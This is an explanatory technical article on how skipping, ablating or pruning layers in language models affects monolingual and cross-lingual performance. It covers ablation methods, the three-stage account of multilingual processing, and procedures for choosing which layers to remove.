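# Layer Skipping and Layer Ablation in Language Models: Effects on Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Performance

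## What layer-removal experiments try to find out

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer slightly changes the model's internal representation of the text. In a layer-removal experiment, a researcher disables some of those layers in a trained model, gives it the same tests as the intact model, and sees which abilities fail. If the model still answers questions in English but no longer translates into Chinese, the missing layers mattered more for translation than for answering questions in English.

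Layer ablation means removing or replacing a layer's contribution to see what fails. The simplest kind is layer skipping, which passes a layer's input unchanged to the next layer. Layer pruning removes layers permanently, usually to make a model smaller and faster.

Multilingual researchers remove layers to learn whether understanding a language, solving a task and producing another language depend on different layers. If a few late layers control the output language, for example, a developer whose model keeps replying in English can retrain only those layers.

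### How text passes through a model

Most of the models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Such a model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. It predicts the next token from the ones so far, appends it to the text and repeats. The smallest model in Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*).

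Each layer, which many papers call a block, has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for the last token can take in something from any earlier token. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an adjustment and adds it on. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps for layer l, where h is the vector and Norm rescales it to a standard size:

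- aₗ = Attention(Norm(hₗ))
- ĥₗ = hₗ + aₗ
- mₗ = FeedForward(Norm(ĥₗ))
- hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + mₗ

The full update is hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes it as something every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

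A model can run with a layer missing because each layer adds to the vector it receives. Skipping layer l means setting hₗ₊₁ = hₗ, which removes that layer's two adjustments but keeps everything the earlier layers added. The next layer still receives a vector of the right size, though one slightly different from its usual input.

Language models usually still work well after losing a layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Removing the first layer again severely damaged performance. Lad and colleagues suspect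 that residual connections let training build many shallow, partly redundant paths through the network, so losing one seldom ruins the prediction.

A layer can supply something that later layers need or directly influence the final prediction, and skipping it removes both contributions at once. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems, the later layers still computed much the same things, yet the output suffered about as much as it did from skipping earlier layers. A large loss is therefore not enough to tell which role the missing layer played. Average next-token prediction on mostly English text can also miss serious damage, because a model could do well on it after losing the ability to write Hindi.

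### What papers mean by "cross-lingual"

Comparisons between languages run into a problem of vocabulary here, since researchers use "cross-lingual" for at least five different things:

- **Translation.** The model receives a text in one language and must produce its equivalent in another.
- **Transfer.** The model learns a task in one language and takes the test in another, as when developers train a chatbot to follow instructions in English only and then try it in French.
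- **Questions and answers in different languages.** The question is in one language and the answer must come in another. Close relatives mix languages within the prompt, for example English instructions around a Japanese question.
- **Plain non-English performance.** The instructions, the question and the answer are all in, say, Arabic.
- **The language of the tuning text.** The researcher uses text in one language to decide which layers to remove, or to retrain the model, and then tests it in another.

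Translation, transfer and answering across languages are cross-lingual tasks because success requires two languages. An exam entirely in Arabic is monolingual, even though it isn't in English. The language of the tuning text is part of the researcher's method rather than the test, which may well be monolingual.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, give two examples of that last sense, neither of which measures translation. They set the boundaries between groups of layers by tuning on the Chinese part of XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and then applied those boundaries to other languages and tasks. They also retrained selected neurons using only non-English text, and average English scores rose from 41.1 to 44.6.

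Results for one sense of "cross-lingual performance" do not carry over to another, even with the same model and the same questions. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU in six languages. With the whole prompt in the tested language, the model chose the right answer 51.8% of the time and replied in that language 45.2% of the time. When they switched only the instructions to English, accuracy rose to 60.5% and replies in the right language fell to 8.4%. Whether English instructions appear to help or hurt cross-lingual performance therefore depends on which score is reported.

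### The three-stage account

Most researchers who remove layers from multilingual models have in mind a three-stage account in which early layers map the input language into representations that all languages share, middle layers solve the task in those representations, and late layers produce the output language. This account came from looking inside intact models, not from removing layers.

The instrument was the logit lens. Since the vector has the same size after every layer, a researcher can apply the unembedding matrix early, say after layer 40 of 80, and read off which token the model would predict if the stack ended there. Wendler and colleagues did this with prompts that had one obvious next word. In one, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then "fleur", and had to supply the Chinese for "flower". On translation prompts in the 80-layer Llama 2 they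 found three phases:

- In layers 1–40 the lens yielded nearly random tokens.
- In layers 41–70 it yielded the right concept, but in English ("flower").
- In layers 71–80 the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues found that much of the vector in the middle layers pointed in directions that had no bearing on the next token and that the lens cannot detect. They proposed that the model works there with abstract concepts that merely lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues made the stronger claim that the model converts the query into English, reasons in English and then reverts to the original language.

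Tamo and colleagues give a current version of the account. They compared the vectors that Qwen-3-32B computed for the same prompt in English and in five other languages. From layer 6 to layer 55, the cosine similarities (1 means the same direction) were 0.95 to 0.99 for most languages and just under 0.9 for Hindi. After layer 55 the vectors became less similar, and the logit lens began to favour the target language only in these later layers. Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the last two layers. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the share of replies in the right language rose from 65.6% to 99.2%, and accuracy rose from 66.6% to 86.8%. Retraining randomly chosen layers destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. These results show that the last layers are a good place to repair language control, but not quite that the untouched model controls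 language there.

The logit lens and similarity scores show what a vector resembles, but the model may not use that information. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the vectors directly. While a Llama 2 model was translating "lemon" from French to Chinese, they overwrote its vector for the last token with one from a run that was translating "book" from German to Italian. Overwriting the vector at layers 12–16 produced "lemon" in Italian, while overwriting it at later layers produced "book" in Italian. The output language and the concept can therefore change separately, as any version of the three-stage account requires.

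Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, extended this kind of intervention to whole sentences in three newer models. In a 34-layer Gemma model, the transplanted vector carried a default signal for English at layers 15–16 and the content of the sentence from layer 17. The choice of a specific non-English language settled only around layer 24. Some researchers dispute this account, but the output language has been found to emerge late in many models.

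Studies differ on where the "late" layers begin, so two experiments that both remove them may have little in common. In the Llama 2 study, the last phase is the final eighth of the layers. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) places the shift to the target language around the fourth layer from the end. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) divides a 24-layer model into layers 0–9, 10–15 and 16–23, which makes the last block a third of the model.

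### What the account predicts

Suppose a model's shared representations lie close to English, and a researcher removes enough layers to disable one stage. Without the early layers, the model cannot convert a Hindi question into a usable shared representation, so it answers a garbled version of the question. English questions need less conversion and should be affected less. Without the middle layers, the model cannot do the task in any language, so English and Hindi scores should fall together. Without the late layers, the model has a solution but cannot express it in Hindi, so it answers in English, which does no harm if the user requested English.

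In translation, removing early layers should hurt most when the source language is not English, and removing late layers should hurt most when the target language is not English.

| Layers removed | English task | Non-English task | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Smaller loss | Large loss: wrong answers, in the right language | Meaning lost, mainly from non-English sources |
| Middle | Large loss | Similarly large loss, in the right language | Meaning damaged, in the right language |
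| Late | Small loss | Right answers in the wrong language, usually English | Right meaning in the wrong language; small loss into English |

The prediction concerns the differences between columns much more than the size of any one loss. Early layers also join word fragments into words, and late layers also prepare the vector for the final scoring. English needs both, so removing whole layers will reduce English performance in every row. The prediction in the middle cell for translation is the vaguest, because a plain sentence contains little to "solve" and the account gives no firm reason to expect the same damage as in arithmetic.

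Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons instead of layers. They identified the neurons that respond consistently to a given language, around 0.13% of the total, and switched them off one stage at a time in two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. Switching them off in the early layers lowered reading comprehension scores by a point or less in English, but by 7.9 points in Vicuna and 7.4 in Mistral for the other languages, which largely matches the prediction in the top row of the table. In the middle layers, Vicuna lost about 15 to 16 points in both English and the other languages. Mistral's results fit the predictions less well, with a loss of 3.9 points in English and 8.7 in the other languages.

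The evidence is weakest for the late stage. On a summarisation task, switching off its language-specific neurons lowered non-English scores by 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, and left English scores unchanged. The effect is in the expected direction but small. Removing a whole layer is also much less selective, because it takes out components shared across languages along with the language-specific neurons.

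### Single and double dissociation

Interpreting the table requires a rule from neuropsychology about dissociations. A dissociation occurs when removing a part harms one ability much more than another. Suppose that skipping layers 20–24 of a model cuts its translation score from 80 to 30 but leaves its English question-answering score at 75. This single dissociation appears to show that layers 20–24 are for translation.

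If skipping five layers harms translation more than question-answering, this is much weaker evidence than it looks that those layers are specific to translation. Translation may just be more fragile. Perhaps the skipped layers supported some general quality of the model's processing, and question-answering needs only 70% of that quality while translation needs 95%. Skipping five layers elsewhere in the model might then give the same result.

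A double dissociation requires a second injury with the opposite effect. For example, skipping layers 10–14 might ruin question-answering but spare translation. In the classic case, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension, so neither ability can be just a more fragile version of the other.

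*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* sets out Schmidt and Biafora's short proof of this reasoning. Suppose a single quantity p, such as general processing quality, determines both scores, and neither score ever falls when p rises. Then p must be higher in the model without layers 10–14 than in the other damaged model, because its translation is much better, but also lower, because its question-answering is much worse. Both cannot be true, so no single quantity of this kind explains the results. A single dissociation does not produce this contradiction.

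Layer-removal experiments can test the three-stage account by looking for a double dissociation between solving the task and producing output in the right language. If the account is correct, removing middle layers should make the answers worse without affecting the output language, and removing late layers should do the reverse.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) came close to such a result in *Translation Heads*. They studied attention heads, the small parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. They identified one set, the language heads, that carries the identity of the target language, and a mostly different set, the translation heads, that carries the meaning of the source sentence. Then they silenced 1% of the heads at a time in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Without the language heads, the model could no longer write in the requested language when translating out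 of English, and it mixed several languages within one sentence. Without the translation heads, translations into English stayed in English but lost their quality. Silencing random heads had no comparable effect.

The scores do not show a clean double dissociation. When the model translated out of English, removing the language heads also ruined both measures of translation quality, so the scores do not establish that the meaning survived. When it translated into English, it kept to the right language whichever heads were removed, presumably because English is its default.

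Lasnier and colleagues also tested only translation, so they did not establish whether the heads they studied serve monolingual tasks as well. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) tests this with its own selection of ten heads important for translation. Disabling them harmed translation, as expected, but also made the model worse at telling correct from incorrect answers in monolingual tests, which shows that these ten heads are not used only for translation.

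Even a perfect double dissociation rules out only a single shared quantity behind both tasks, and two partly separate quantities are enough to produce it. Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks can show a double dissociation even when their mechanisms overlap almost completely, and *Systemic neuropsychology* points to artificial neural networks that showed double dissociations without containing separate modules. A language model is a distributed network of this sort. If removing middle and late layers did produce opposite losses, it would show only that solving and speaking do not depend on all the same layers to the same degree.

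## How to remove a layer

Testing for a double dissociation requires removing layers from the model. Different methods of doing this remove different things, so whether a layer seems necessary can depend on the method.

The layer equations given earlier describe the pre-norm design, so called because the rescaling comes before each part. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, combine the two adjustments into one contribution, Δₗ = aₗ + mₗ, so that the intact layer computes hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Δₗ. The common interventions change that as follows:

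| Intervention | What the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| Skip the layer | hₗ |
| Disable only its attention | hₗ + FeedForward(Norm(hₗ)) |
| Disable only its feed-forward part | hₗ + aₗ |
| Mean ablation | hₗ + Δ̄ₗ, where Δ̄ₗ is the layer's average contribution over a sample of text |
| Random weights | hₗ + Δ′ₗ, where Δ′ₗ comes from the same layer after random reinitialisation and retraining |
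| Linear map | ĥₗ + mₗT, where the matrix T stands in for the n layers after layer l |

### Skipping and mean ablation

Suppose a vector has only two numbers. The input to a layer is (2, 1), the layer's contribution for this token is (0.5, −1), and its average contribution over many texts is (0.5, −0.2).

- The intact layer gives (2, 1) + (0.5, −1) = (2.5, 0).
- Skipping gives (2, 1).
- Mean ablation gives (2, 1) + (0.5, −0.2) = (2.5, 0.8).

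The layer's contribution is the sum of its average contribution, (0.5, −0.2), and a part specific to this input, (0, −0.8). Skipping the layer removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the input-specific part.

Many papers call skipping "zero ablation" because it sets the layer's contribution to zero, leaving the vector already in the residual stream intact. Zeroing can mislead because a component may do little except add a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers were trained with that 100 present, so zeroing the head could do great damage even though its output never depends on the text. In the small model studied there, replacing the outputs of the first layer's heads with their averages raised the mean squared error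 only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that those outputs hardly varied with the input.

A drop in performance after skipping a layer shows that the model relied on something from that layer, possibly just a constant. A drop after mean ablation is better evidence that the model relied on something that varies with the input. Neither method identifies what the layer contributed.

The result of mean ablation also depends on which texts are averaged, which matters a lot in multilingual work. Suppose a late layer adds the same "write Hindi" signal to every Hindi prompt. Averaging over Hindi prompts preserves that signal, so the layer looks irrelevant to the output language, whereas averaging over twenty languages removes most of it. The choice of texts varies even in English studies. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) averages over grammatical sentences,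 while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) averages over deliberately corrupted versions of the test inputs.

Replacing activations with zeros or with their means sometimes gives similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. The study of syntactic agreement compared the two methods on single units in several models. The performance losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families, where average activations were close to zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages were further from zero. These results don't show how closely the two methods agree for whole layers.

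### Other replacement values

There are alternatives to both, since a transformer has no null value for a missing component, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, and every ablation has to write something in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the main ones:

- Resample ablation inserts the component's value from a different, randomly chosen input.
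- Counterfactual ablation inserts its value from a matched input that lacks the relevant information, for instance the same sentence with other names.
- Optimal ablation, their own proposal, inserts whichever constant does the least damage on the task.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt performance. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss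 under mean ablation. By their reasoning, most of the damage from zeroing came from the misleading value rather than the missing information.

Optimal ablation has a weakness in multilingual tests. If every test item requires an answer in Hindi, the least harmful constant may well push the model towards Hindi, which would restore the effect the researcher meant to remove.

The replacement value matters even more in the reverse experiment, where researchers keep a few components and replace the rest. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the original prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zeros, 5% when they were means and 3% when they were resampled. When researchers replaced only the components that seemed important, the corresponding measure of their necessity varied only from 74% to 81%.

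### Disabling half a layer

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) disabled the attention part of one layer at a time in four models as the models translated between English and French. The feed-forward part of that layer still ran, using the previous layer's output directly.

Attention runs before the feed-forward part, so disabling the feed-forward part leaves the same layer's attention output unchanged. Disabling attention also changes the feed-forward output, because the feed-forward part then receives hₗ instead of ĥₗ. The losses from disabling each part separately need not add up to the loss from skipping the whole layer.

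Only attention moves information between positions, so a drop in performance after disabling a layer's attention suggests that the layer needed information from elsewhere in the text, such as a source word or the instruction to translate. The drop could also come from the resulting change in the feed-forward output. Disabling the feed-forward part instead leaves the layer's attention in place and removes the processing that follows at each position, although attention in later layers may depend on that processing.

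Sia and colleagues also ran an experiment that is easily confused with this one. They hid the instructions and worked examples from a given layer onwards, but the model could still attend to the sentence it had to translate, and all the layers still ran.

### Retraining and linear maps

If a model is retrained after layers are removed, the remaining layers can learn to make up for the loss. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, dropped layers from BERT, an older model for classifying text, and then fine-tuned what was left on each task for three epochs (passes through the training data). Without the top six of its twelve layers, BERT lost only 2.91 points on average. Six layers with some training are therefore nearly enough for those tasks, but this doesn't show that the original model did not use its top six.

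A layer can also be reset to random weights. Sajjad and colleagues cite earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues, who did this to individual layers before fine-tuning. The layer keeps its size and can still be trained, but it loses everything it learned in pre-training. A lower score after fine-tuning means that what the layer had learned helped the model learn the task. If the score doesn't change, the layer may have been unimportant, or the task's training data may have been enough to replace what was lost.

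A linear map also repairs the model, with much less computation. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, remove n consecutive layers and fit one matrix T to imitate them. They run the intact model on a small calibration text and record three vectors for every token: the feed-forward output mₗ of the last layer before the gap, the vector ĥₗ to which the model adds it, and the vector hₗ₊ₙ₊₁ that comes out after the gap. Then they choose T so that ĥₗ + mₗT comes as close as possible to hₗ₊ₙ₊₁. If the rows of M, Ĥ and H hold these vectors for all tokens, the least-squares solution is

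T = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ(H − Ĥ)

The feed-forward part ends with a matrix multiplication, so in most models T can merge into that matrix and the repaired model needs no extra parameters.

If the model still translates well after a single matrix fitted to calibration text replaces the removed layers, their effect on translation was roughly linear, though it may have been large. If it doesn't, either the layers did something a single matrix cannot approximate, or the calibration text was unsuitable. For example, a matrix fitted to English text may not match what the layers do with Hindi.

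Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, chose layers that the linear map could replace well, then removed those same layers without the map. Perplexity was about four times as high on average as with the map, and almost fifteen times as high in the worst case. Layer-removal results with and without this linear repair are therefore hardly comparable.

### What papers often leave unstated

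Two papers may both report that ablating layer 15 ruined translation, even though one skipped the whole layer and the other disabled only its attention. They may also have ablated different layers, because papers number layers differently. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) counts from 0, while *A Rigor-Matched Audit of Periodic-Step Layer Skipping for Efficient LLM Inference* (Sikdar, 2026) counts from 1, so layer 15 in the first is layer 16 in the second.

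The teams may also have removed the layer at different times. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer token by token. At every layer, it stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which let later tokens attend to that token. A researcher can switch a layer off while the model reads the prompt, while it writes the answer, or throughout. Many multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities of given answers, so the model writes nothing and the layer is off for the whole text.

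In translation, it matters whether a layer is skipped while the model processes the prompt, which contains the source sentence, or while it generates the translation. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B could change the prediction at the current token considerably but had very little effect on predictions for later tokens. Skipping a late layer only during the prompt should therefore do much less harm than skipping it during the answer.

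Some methods for speeding up models use the full model in only one phase, either reading the prompt or writing the output. *POP* (2026) describes a model that skips its deep layers while reading and uses all of them while writing. *OverFill* (2025) uses the full model for reading and a smaller, retrained part of it for writing. *RidgeFill* (2026) approximates only what the late layers store for the prompt, and contrasts this with linear replacement in the style of Shopkhoev and colleagues, which applies to every token in both phases.

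Skipping a layer only during the prompt has two traps:

- The skipped layer stores no keys or values. When it comes back on for the answer, it cannot attend to the prompt at all, which is a much larger injury than the researcher intended. POP avoids this by still computing the keys and values from the vector that reaches the layer, at less than 5% of the cost of running it.
- The pass over the last prompt token also produces the first token of the answer, which may already commit the model to a language. POP uses the full model for that prediction. An experimenter who skips the layer there too has interfered with the output.

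Zhang and colleagues compared skipping a layer throughout with skipping it only while the model processed the prompt, mainly in Qwen3 models solving school mathematics problems. In both cases, removing middle layers disturbed the later layers' contributions most. They also subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that later layer. This tests whether the later layer directly uses the earlier layer's contribution, but not whether the final answer depends on it.

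Papers also differ in whether they remove one layer or a contiguous group, and the effect of removing a group is not the sum of the effects of removing each layer alone. Su and colleagues removed layers in adjacent pairs and tested about 53,000 combinations across four models. Excluding the few pairs that were essential to the models, removing two nearby pairs did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each pair separately. This extra harm shrank as the pairs got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It persisted under mean ablation, which replaces the missing layers with their average contributions.

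Plain skipping is especially harmful when the skipped layers are contiguous. When Su and colleagues removed four or more pairs, removing the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than removing the best scattered set. When they replaced each gap with a linear map, removing a single block was close to the best choice, because one map can approximate a whole run of layers. If removing layer 15, 16 or 17 alone appears harmless, that does not show that all three can be removed together.

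### Early exit and temporary skipping

Early exit stops at a chosen layer and sends the vector straight to the unembedding matrix. This is the same operation as the logit lens, except that the model outputs the resulting token. Elhoushi and colleagues note that it amounts to skipping every layer from that point to the end. Early exit therefore cannot test the middle stage of the three-stage account separately, unlike ordinary skipping, which can remove a middle layer and still run the later ones.

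In some systems, the exit point varies from token to token. Sikdar describes one that computes the probability of the most likely next token after each layer and stops once that probability passes a threshold. Easy tokens therefore use fewer layers than hard ones, so little can be learned about any particular layer from the final score.

SWIFT, another system in Sikdar's audit, skips layers only to write a quick draft. The full model then checks each drafted token and corrects the ones it rejects, so in theory the output has the same probability distribution as the intact model's. A good translation from such a system therefore doesn't show that the skipped layers were unnecessary.

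### Models trained to tolerate missing layers

The effect of removing a layer also depends on whether the model was trained with layers missing. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips each layer at random during training, with a probability of 0.2 in most of the paper's experiments. Models trained this way were still useful after every other layer was removed, without any retraining, while ordinary models performed poorly after the same removal.

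Elhoushi and colleagues brought the idea up to date in 2026, with models of up to 8.2 billion parameters. For a skipping probability p, their training update is

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + MₗΔₗ / (1 − p)

where Mₗ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the layer's average contribution the same as without skipping. In the version they recommend, p rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last, and falls to zero over the course of training. For a model with 3.9 billion parameters and a maximum p of 0.8, they report these prediction losses (lower is better):

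| Layers in use | Ordinary training | Training with skipped layers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Every other layer | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| First three quarters | 3.834 | 2.143 |

The two models perform almost equally well when intact, but only one collapses when layers are removed. The size of a collapse therefore partly reflects how the model was trained, not just how much the missing layers contributed. Tolerance also depends on the kind of removal. Training that dropped only alternate layers protected best against skipping middle layers but did not help with early exit.

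### Removing part of a layer

Researchers often remove components smaller than a whole layer, such as single attention heads. The attention adjustment aₗ is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads, so zeroing one head removes one term and leaves the others. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the number of tests as the number of layers times the number of heads in each. A 7-billion-parameter Llama with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore needs 1,024 tests, compared with 32 for whole layers, and testing pairs of heads would add more.

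In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. After a researcher removes an expert, the router usually picks from those that remain, so another expert processes the token instead. *SlimWise* (2026) describes a system that keeps different sets of experts for reading the prompt and for writing the answer. This is easier than skipping different layers in the two phases, because every attention part still stores its keys and values.

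The smallest thing a researcher can remove is a single direction from a layer's contribution. If v is a vector of length 1 whose direction distinguishes Hindi from other languages, replacing Δₗ with Δₗ − (Δₗ · v)v removes that direction. In the earlier example, with v = (0, 1), the contribution (0.5, −1) becomes (0.5, 0) and the layer's output becomes (2.5, 1). Applying the same formula to the whole residual stream would also erase whatever earlier layers added along v, so the experiment would test the direction rather than the layer.

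Earlier studies that Qian and Scherrer review found neurons and sets of directions specific to a language, and could steer a model's output language by changing them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) set one language's features to zero in the late layers and added another's, which moved words in the new language well up the model's ranking of next tokens. This shows that these features can push the model towards a language. It doesn't show that removing them alone would make the model lose the old language, because the experiment also added features.

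## How to choose which layers to remove

Most procedures for choosing which layers to remove come from pruning, which aims to find layers that a model can lose with little harm to its performance. A researcher looking for a dissociation instead wants layers whose removal ruins one ability and spares another. The same procedures serve both purposes, but they differ greatly in how much compute they need and how much their results depend on the text used to choose the layers.

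### Testing by removal

The most direct procedure is a sweep:

1. Test the intact model.
2. Skip the first layer and repeat the test.
3. Restore that layer, skip the next one, and continue to the end of the stack.

Testing the removal of each layer in turn takes 32 tests for a 32-layer model, plus one on the intact model. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama 2 7B and Baichuan2 7B, a mainly Chinese model. Many middle and later layers could be removed individually with little damage, while the initial layers and the last one often mattered more. In Llama's last layer, nearly all the damage came from losing the feed-forward part. Removing it raised perplexity on a sample of books from 7.60 to 12.35, while removing the attention part raised it only to 7.65. Men and colleagues suspect that the last feed-forward part works as an extension of the final scoring step. If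 so, such tests will tend to show that the last layer is important in every language, whether or not it helps choose the output language.

A sweep's results also depend on the test used. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, swept several models on ten datasets. In OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, removing layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics data and about 1% on programming data. In Mistral, removing layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on mathematics and lowered it by about 6% on programming.

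A sweep of single layers misses damage that appears only when several layers are gone, so some researchers remove contiguous groups instead. Shopkhoev and colleagues removed layers 1–8 of Llama 3 8B, then layers 2–9, and so on to the end. A 32-layer model has 25 such groups of eight. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, found a group without any removal tests. For each group of n layers starting at layer l, they computed the angle between the vector that enters the group and the vector that leaves it:

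d = (1/π) arccos( hₗ · hₗ₊ₙ / (|hₗ| |hₗ₊ₙ|) )

They took this angle at the last token of each text, averaged it over many texts, and removed the group with the smallest value.

Greedy removal allows the missing layers to be scattered and re-tests the remaining ones after every loss:

1. Skip each layer in turn and find the one whose loss does the least harm.
2. Remove that layer for good.
3. Sweep the remaining layers of the damaged model, and repeat until enough layers are gone.

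*SLEB* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2024) scored each candidate layer by how well the model predicted 128 samples of English Wikipedia text without it. Someone pruning a translation model could use translation quality instead. Results on Meta's OPT-6.7B showed why the remaining layers should be re-tested after each removal. In a single sweep, the seven least harmful layers to remove were 3 to 8 and 10, which are nearly consecutive, and removing them together badly damaged the model. The greedy procedure removed layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order, and perplexity stayed much closer to the intact model's.

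To remove 8 of 32 layers, the greedy procedure tests 32 candidates, then 31, and so on down to 25:

| Procedure | Evaluations to choose 8 of 32 layers |
|---|---|
| Ranking by similarity of vectors | 1 pass over the calibration text |
| Every contiguous group of 8 | 25 |
| Single sweep | 32 |
| Greedy removal | 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 |
| Every possible set of 8 | 10,518,300 |

At one minute per evaluation, greedy removal takes just under four hours and the exhaustive search takes about twenty years.

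Greedy removal never puts a layer back, so it can miss a better set that begins with a poor-looking choice, as Hinostroza and colleagues point out. As a compromise, evolutionary search scores a batch of candidate sets, keeps the best, swaps a few layers in and out of them, and scores again. In *EvoPress* (2024), such a search took about half an hour to choose 8 or 16 layers to remove from Mistral 7B.

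### Block Influence

The cheapest of these procedures is to rank the layers by how much each one changes the vector. The usual score is Block Influence, which Men and colleagues introduced in *ShortGPT*:

BIₗ = 1 − average of [ hₗ · hₗ₊₁ / (|hₗ| |hₗ₊₁|) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, and the average runs over all tokens of a calibration text. In the earlier two-number example, the layer turned (2, 1) into (2.5, 0). The cosine similarity of those vectors is 0.89, so the layer's influence for that token is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. A layer that doesn't change the vector's direction has an influence of 0.

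Men and colleagues ran the intact model on a set of books, recorded the vectors between layers, scored each layer and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. This method scores every layer in one pass over the text. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B took under nine minutes on average with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with greedy removal guided by accuracy.

In 2024, studies using this kind of ranking suggested that deep layers were largely dispensable. Men and colleagues removed layers 21–29 from the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, and its score on the MMLU exam fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. Gromov and colleagues were able to remove roughly half the layers of Llama 2 70B, with a little retraining, before its exam scores collapsed. After retraining, deleting the deepest layers but keeping the final one worked almost as well as choosing layers by angle.

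The same kind of removal did much more damage on other tests than on multiple-choice exams. When Men and colleagues pruned Llama 2 7B, its score for writing one-sentence summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers at all lowered scores on school mathematics and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages.

Procedures that choose layers by testing the model after removal do not always select deep layers. The sets of layers removed in *EvoPress* included some shallow layers, and the central ones were often kept. Song and colleagues' greedy procedure removed mostly early layers from OPT-13B but middle and late ones from Llama 2 13B.

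Deep layers may look inactive partly because the pre-norm design keeps each layer's adjustment about the same size while the residual stream keeps growing. Adding (0, 1) to (2, 0) gives a Block Influence of 0.106, but adding it to (10, 0) gives only 0.005. Men and colleagues derived this effect mathematically for untrained models and observed the same pattern in trained ones. They took it as a sign that deep layers do little, but it shows only that a deep layer has to add more than an early one to turn the vector equally far.

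### Why a small turn can matter

A layer can turn the vector only slightly and still be indispensable, because later layers may amplify the change. A late layer might also turn the vector just enough to make the Hindi word more likely than the English one, which changes the language of the answer.

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that no Block Influence score above zero, however small, guarantees that a layer is safe to remove. For any dataset and any such score, they can construct a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and which answers every item correctly until that layer is removed, then gets every item wrong. In this construction, the critical layer makes a subtle change that later layers magnify, while the other layers make large changes to parts of the vector that don't affect the answer, which inflates their scores.

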